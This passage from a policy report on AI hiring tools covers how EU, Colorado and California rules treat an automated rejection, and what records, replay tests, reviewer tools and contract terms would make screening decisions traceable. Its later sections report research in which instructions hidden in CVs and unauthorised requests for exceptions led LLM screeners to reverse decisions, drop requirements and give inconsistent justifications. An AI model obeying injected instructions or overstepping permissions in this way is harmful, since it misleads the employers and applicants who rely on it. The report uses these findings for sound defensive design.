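CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, makes a similar argument about Colorado. It complained that the act covers any output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision, and asked for a test closer to California's. The low threshold is intentional, however, and serves a purpose, because under California's test an employer can avoid the duties by showing that a person was involved. The ICO found that many employers believed their managers were deciding when software probably was. The law firm Bryan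 Cave Leighton Paisner notes in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that there would be little reason to use the tool if its output were only a trivial factor.

Employers had more reason in the summer to complain that "materially influence" was too vague to plan around. The adopted rules have since added a presumption, a list of evidence that can rebut it and a worked example from hiring. It is still unclear how much evidence is enough. One question under the rules is whether a recruiter had "the time reasonably necessary" for her review, and that time may differ between a warehouse job and a senior post.

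Businesses also objected to the timetable and the cost. When they asked for more time, the Department replied in its cover letter to the October draft that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026) objected to this reply in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. He wrote that such a statement doesn't bind anyone or define its terms. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or for staged deadlines. He also pointed out that the Department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs.

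He has a point about the timetable, since employers got the adopted rules only six weeks before the act takes effect. But they have known the basic duties since May, and the act itself gives them 60 days to fix violations, so this does not depend on the attorney general's discretion. The missing cost analysis is a more serious gap, because without it neither side can say whether the notices and reviews would take a typical employer a few hours a month or require a full-time post. Consumer groups wanted stronger rules from the Department, and two of them asked for these jointly with EPIC, a privacy organisation.

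### One rejection under three sets of rules

Suppose Marta applies for the same job in the EU, Colorado and California after the rules in each place have taken effect. Each time, the parser misdates her payroll work, she scores 68, and the haulage company rejects her automatically. The table shows what she could obtain in each place.

| | EU AI Act | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that the employer uses the tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
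| Told after the rejection, without asking | No | Yes, within 30 days | No |
| Reasons | Tool's role and main elements of the decision, on request | Tool's role; also her score and the main reasons under the August draft | How the tool used her data and how the employer used the result, on request |
| Correction of her work history | Under the GDPR | Yes | Under existing privacy law |
| Human review | Only under the GDPR | If commercially reasonable | Only if the employer offers it |
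| Minimum period for records | Six months for logs | Three years | Four years |

Colorado's law gives her the most help soonest, because she does not have to know to ask. In the EU, she would rely mainly on the GDPR, because software made the decision to reject her. If a recruiter had considered her score of 68 before turning her down, Article 86 would matter more in the EU, and Colorado would still require the notice unless the company could rebut the presumption. In California, she could then lose all her rights under the privacy rules.

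None of these laws clearly requires software that lets a reviewer replace a score. The AI Act comes closest, because Article 14 requires that a reviewer be able to override the output, but a vendor could argue that a recruiter does this whenever she moves a low-scoring applicant to the interview folder. The Colorado bill and California's privacy rules cover authority over the decision, not over the score. Privacy International found with Talenteria that a recruiter can have that authority while the wrong score stays attached to the applicant.

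The laws also do not require that a person open low-scoring applications before the employer rejects them, or that the employer count how often its recruiters disagree with the tool. Colorado's rules give employers a reason to keep that count, since disagreements can help rebut the presumption that the tool is covered, but an employer that accepts that its tool is covered does not need it.

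## What a tool must record, explain and let a reviewer do

The laws in Europe, Colorado and California make employers keep some records, but none lists everything needed to trace a recommendation. A buyer can write that list into a contract, and a regulator could make it a standard. Either way, each requirement needs a test that a vendor can fail. A requirement that the tool be "transparent" has no such test, but anyone can check in a minute whether the screen shows a CV beside the fields the parser took from it.

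### The decision record

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh borrow an approach from English administrative law, where courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. They suggest recording a model's inputs and outputs, the software version, the time, and what the software showed its users. They also insist on recording what actually happened, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* recommends similar records for hiring, including what the recruiter reviewed and whether the employer used a score as one input, a cutoff or a ranking.

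Neither source gives a full list of fields for a match score. The list below combines their proposals with the points where tracing failed in the cases described earlier. The last column is an inference from those cases.

| Field | What it would hold for Marta | What it lets someone find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Her original PDF and the job posting as it stood that day | Whether the parser misread her CV |
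| Model and prompt version | The parser version, the model version and the full prompt | Which software to run again |
| Settings | Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model's randomness setting | Whether the employer's choices changed the result |
| Raw output | Three months of payroll work; 80, 60 and 50 points; the model's full reply | Whether 68 is the right total |
| Threshold | 70 | Why she failed |
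| Rank | 212th of 900 | How likely a recruiter was to reach her name |
| What the reviewer saw | Nothing | Whether anyone had the evidence |
| What the reviewer did | Nothing; the software rejected her at 10:14 | Whether a person decided |

The record also has to keep evidence separate from exceptions, as Roy and colleagues argue. If a manager waives the payroll requirement for an applicant and the software marks it as met, a later reviewer can't tell whether the applicant had the experience, the manager made an exception or the tool made a mistake.

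In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026), an independent researcher, proposes that a record holds enough if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the outcome, see what it may be relied on for, repeat the decision (or learn why that is impossible) and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. The fields in the table cover the material, the rule and who or what decided, but they omit what the score does not establish, how long it holds and where to challenge it. Those gaps matter because some software searches past applicants for new vacancies. Marta's 68 came from one payroll posting, so her record should limit the score to that vacancy.

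Software can check only part of this. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, none of them about hiring. A standard format check rejected all 51 that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, including records with an answer left blank. Brandes chose the faults, so the counts do not predict how the check would do on real records. But a vendor could include every field on a buyer's list, leave some empty, and still pass such a check.

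A false record passes every automatic check, so a tester has to compare it with something outside it, such as the CV or a log that the employer cannot edit. The software should also write the record when it issues the decision. An account written a month later may be accurate, but a reader can't tell it from a justification thought of afterwards.

### Replaying a stored case

With a complete record, a tester can run Marta's case again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a paper on failures of AI agents, describes a method that would suit a hiring tool. First, the tester runs the language model's stored reply through the rest of the software, without calling the model again. Applying the weights to 80, 60 and 50 must give exactly 68. Any other total means the record is incomplete or the software has changed.

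Then she sends the stored prompt to the same model version, knowing the reply may differ. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the small commercial model GPT-4o mini gave different outputs to identical requests about a quarter of the time, even with the randomness setting at zero. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so less than a tenth of the time. The software developer Willison quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which says the main reason is that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the servers are.

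*Causal Agent Replay* therefore reports how often the repeated action matches the original. The equivalent for a hiring tool would be the share of reruns that give the same recommendation, along with the range of scores. Suppose 20 reruns of Marta's application give totals between 66 and 72, and 14 fall below 70. The match rate is 70%, and the employer learns that chance may have decided her rejection.

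A tool's replies to the same input don't need to match word for word. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of LLMs in finance, counts changed figures and citations separately from changed wording. In hiring, a different employment date or score matters much more than a rephrased summary.

Exact replay is possible, but it makes the model run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that software for running language models can remove the effect of batch size with an average slowdown of about 34%. This option must also have been on during the original run. The server operator has to switch it on, so a vendor that rents a commercial model can't do it alone.

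How much score instability an employer can tolerate depends on its cutoff. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) describes scores as broadly consistent across runs, with an average shift of less than one point. But when the models were given only CVs, strong candidates averaged 4.20 and moderate ones 1.95. On such a short scale, a shift of half a point could move someone across the cutoff.

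A stable score can also be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, found language models "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". If the parser wrongly records three months of payroll work for Marta each time it reads her CV, the tool may keep scoring her 68. Replay would confirm how the tool behaves, but a reviewer would need her original CV to find the mistake.

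### A timed tracing drill

Even complete records are of no use if nobody can assemble them from five firms. A timed drill would test whether someone can. No law described so far requires such a drill, and nobody appears to have tried one in hiring, so the details that follow are a starting point.

1. Someone outside the recruitment team draws a rejected application at random, at least three months old, so that any short-lived logs have already expired.
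2. The employer has two working days to produce every field of the decision record, using only the contacts and rights in its contracts.
3. The tester asks the vendor separately for its own log of the application and compares the two.
4. The employer writes the explanation it would send to the applicant, and the tester checks each statement against the record.

If Marta were selected, the tester would see three months of payroll work in the parsed fields and six years in the PDF. If the parsing firm could not say which version it ran that day, the drill would fail at that step and the employer would know which contract to change. The last step catches a letter that gives "limited experience" as the reason without mentioning the score or the threshold. It cannot prove that a language model's stated reasons were its real ones. That requires the repeated tests described in an earlier section.

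One success proves little. Even ten in a row would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure in up to about a quarter of all cases:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

An employer would therefore have to repeat the drill, perhaps every quarter, and keep the results. Passing it shows only that the employer can trace decisions, and the tool could still assess payroll administrators poorly.

### Pass or fail, score or checklist

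The form of a tool's output strongly affects what a recruiter can verify. In the November 2026 audit cited earlier for its findings on names, Roy and colleagues compared six forms of output on the same synthetic CVs. They started with one CV for each of 14 jobs in India, in fields such as law, medicine and information technology, and each CV had all the required qualifications. They then made 14 variants of each by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, which gave 210 CVs in total. Four open models assessed every CV 20 times, giving 16,800 evaluations. When specialists compared pairs of these CVs, about 80% of their judgments agreed with the intended order.

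The formats included a shortlist-or-reject recommendation, a score from 0 to 100, and a rubric that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, for which removing required qualifications lowered the model's average assessment.

| Model | Recommendation, one removed | Score, one removed | Recommendation, three removed | Score, three removed |
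|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 11 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 14 | 11 | 14 |

The recommendation often stayed the same when the applicant no longer met the requirements. For a software engineering job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the CV no longer included three required qualifications, but it still shortlisted the CV every time. The comparison slightly overstates how responsive scores are, because it counted any fall, however small, and random variation alone could lower the average in up to half the jobs.

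The same score cutoff can be stricter in one model than in another. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own shortlist decisions and got 53, 56, 73 and 73. The haulage company's threshold of 70 could therefore become much stricter or more lenient if its vendor changed models.

In their rubrics, all four models reliably detected an added qualification, but detection of a missing required one ranged from 26% of cases (MiniMax) to 87% (DeepSeek). A reviewer can still verify a rubric, because she can check an entry such as "SQL: present" against the CV and correct it. She can't use the CV to tell whether a score of 59 should have been 64. Roy and colleagues also say that the advantage of a rubric is that it exposes each judgment for checking, but they add that nobody has tested whether such records help reviewers find errors.

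When a model misses three-quarters of the gaps, a checklist helps only if someone reviews it. A buyer could require the tool to show a passage from the CV beside every item marked "present" and to calculate the total from the checklist by a fixed rule. A reviewer could then easily spot a missing passage, and correcting an item would update the total automatically.

Comparing applicants directly was the least reliable approach. All four models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. Chen and Xiao avoid this by scoring each CV separately and then comparing the scores. With a tool built that way, someone could also trace Marta's score without seeing other people's applications, although her rank would still depend on their scores.

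### What the reviewer needs

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviewed 40 works on recruitment AI and found none that established that a system could safely make final employment decisions without people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes what people need to oversee AI effectively, using a framework that grew out of a seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and other fields. To monitor a system, an overseer needs to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time available. Marta's case did not meet the first condition, because the information was in a PDF that nobody opened.

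In the framework's hiring example, software transcribes recorded interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and those errors can lower the score. A warning tool therefore shows the sound quality and transcription error rate for each applicant to the hiring manager, who can ignore the score and assess the person herself. A technician watches results across groups and can stop the software, and a compliance officer decides whether reported problems concern fairness. Gaube and colleagues report that writing down the roles exposed a risk that two people officially in charge of oversight would each leave it to the other.

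The warning is a good idea because it gives the manager a specific reason to distrust a particular score. The rest of the example is weaker because it lists lack of time as a risk without setting any time aside, and it leaves the decision to intervene to each overseer's discretion. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring and three other fields but did not measure whether oversight improved.

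A buyer can test these conditions in the vendor's software. The reviewer should be able to open the source passage beside each claim, and to open a rejected application as easily as a shortlisted one. When she overrides a score, the software should prompt her for a reason, keep the original score, and sort the list by her score.

Showing the source passage also helps reviewers detect tampering. Roy and colleagues had users ask the models for exceptions they had no right to grant, and hid instructions to the model inside CVs. In all 93 cases where such an attempt reversed the decision, the model's justification contained a new inconsistency, such as marking a missing qualification as met. This happened in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision held. A reviewer could have found these inconsistencies by comparing the justification with the CV.

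The application around the model should control who may waive a requirement. Roy and colleagues found that models dropped a requirement for an unauthorised user 65% of the time when the prompt had no rule about permissions, and 6% of the time when it had one. They conclude that instructions can specify who has permission, but the application has to check identities and enforce the limits.

A reviewer's time and authority depend more on the employer than on the tool's interface. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. The log provides a rough check on review time, since a manager who clears 600 rejections in an hour has spent an average of six seconds on each. A better check would be to slip a few CVs that the tool is known to misread into the reviewer's queue and count how many she corrects. None of the experiments described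 earlier tried this.

### What it costs to review rejections

Suppose an employer rejects 8,000 applicants in a year and a careful look at each takes five minutes:

8,000 × 5 / 60 ≈ 667 hours

That is about four months of one person's full-time work. A random sample of 400 takes about 33 hours. If reviewers decide that the tool wrongly rejected 20 of the 400, or 5%, the 95% interval is

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.05 ± 0.021

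or roughly 3% to 7%. Across all the rejections, that would be between about 230 and 570 people. For less than a week's work, the employer learns whether it has a serious problem. If the reviewers find no mistakes at all, the true rate is probably below about 0.75%, which could still mean 60 people.

The interval allows only for the luck of the draw. It takes for granted that the reviewers are right, which Dell'Acqua's recruiters often were not. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 5% and reviewers misjudge one application in ten, in either direction. They would report

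0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

or 14%, nearly three times the true rate. A second reviewer could recheck the supposed mistakes along with some of the apparently sound rejections. It would also help to hide the score and mix in some applicants who passed, so that reviewers don't know which ones the tool rejected.

Reviewing a sample does very little for the individual, because each rejected applicant has a one in 20 chance of being in it. If 400 people were wrongly rejected, the reviewers would find about 20 of them. The other 380 or so would get no interview and wouldn't know that anything had gone wrong. An employer that finds a 5% error rate has to act on it. If several of the 20 had two-column CVs, for example, the employer could search the other 7,600 rejections for that layout and review every CV that has it.

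The employer can also select suspicious cases for review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes software that tests individual decisions for bias and sends the flagged ones to a person. It warns that a badly chosen threshold either sends reviewers too many cases or misses harm, and that a threshold set on one group of cases worked poorly on another. Flagged cases can't replace the random sample, because they give no estimate for everyone else, and neither method replaces reviews that applicants request.

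### Contract terms

Most of these requirements depend on firms the employer does not control, so the employer needs them in writing before it buys. Cobbe, Lee and Singh recommend that buyers keep the power to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information, and record the version and conditions of whatever they buy. The cases in earlier sections suggest what such terms should cover for hiring tools.

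For an audit, the employer or an expert it chooses should be able to submit test applications to the live product, as Privacy International did, and publish the results. When someone disputes a result, the expert should also get the data and a working copy of the software, which the teachers' expert in Houston did not have.

The contract should require the vendor to export the whole decision record in a readable format within a fixed number of days, including for a period after the contract ends. This requirement also has to bind the vendor's suppliers, or the customer may be unable to get the parser version and the prompt. A clause stating who must hand over which records when an applicant brings a claim would help avoid a dispute like the one over customers' data in *Mobley v. Workday*.

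Notice of model changes matters because a new model may judge people differently. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models, including the consecutive versions GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from one company, reached different final judgments on 39% of CVs. A useful notice would include both the date of the change and its effect on results. The vendor could run a few hundred stored applications through the old and new versions and report how many people would cross the employer's threshold. Roy and colleagues add that a change to the prompt, the output format or the screening rules can also undo an earlier approval, so the notice term should cover those changes too.

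### Secrecy, gaming, privacy and small employers

Vendors may object that such records would expose their methods. Some of the fields are not the vendor's secrets, since the CV belongs to the applicant and the employer chose the threshold and perhaps the weights. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) proposes a recruitment system that keeps its intermediate results and shows which groups of skills drove a match without revealing its proprietary internals. Prompts are harder to disclose, because a prompt may be most of what a small vendor has built. The vendor could keep it under a duty of confidence and show it only to an auditor, an authority or a court, as the European rulings allow.

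A decision record gives applicants little help in gaming the tool, because the employer stores it and explains one result after the decision. The cruder tricks don't require any knowledge of the scoring. Roy and colleagues found that three of four models frequently followed instructions hidden in a CV when the prompt had no protection against them. Marking the CV's text as untrusted greatly reduced this for two of the three, but Nemotron continued to follow the instructions. Keeping the weights secret would not have prevented this, but a stored copy of the original CV would let an employer find the hidden instructions afterwards.

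The privacy objection to keeping records is stronger. Cobbe, Lee and Singh accept that records kept for review can cause serious harm if they leak, and that recording everything can overwhelm reviewers with material they can't use. They recommend keeping only what a likely review would need, encrypting it, limiting access and logging who views it. The research offers little further guidance, because none of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded evaluated privacy directly.

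One technique from outside hiring might reduce the number of copies. By default, the safety-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) stores a hash of each prompt and reply instead of the text. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if the text is altered. The employer could keep the only full record while the vendor kept the hashes, which would show whether the employer's copy had been altered. But nobody can reconstruct a CV from its hash, so if the employer deletes its copy, the full record is lost.

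Small employers can reasonably say that they have neither a compliance officer nor the bargaining power to change a vendor's contract. Review takes them less time, since a firm that rejects 40 people can read every application in three hours and 20 minutes and doesn't need to sample. Storage is also unlikely to be an obstacle. At one megabyte per application, 10,000 records would take up 10 gigabytes, although interview videos would need far more. The main difficulty is the contract, so vendors should give every customer the record, the export and the change notice as standard features, and regulation should require this if they don't. Until more vendors offer an export like Greenhouse's, a small firm whose tool cannot produce a record can leave the scoring switched off and read the CVs.
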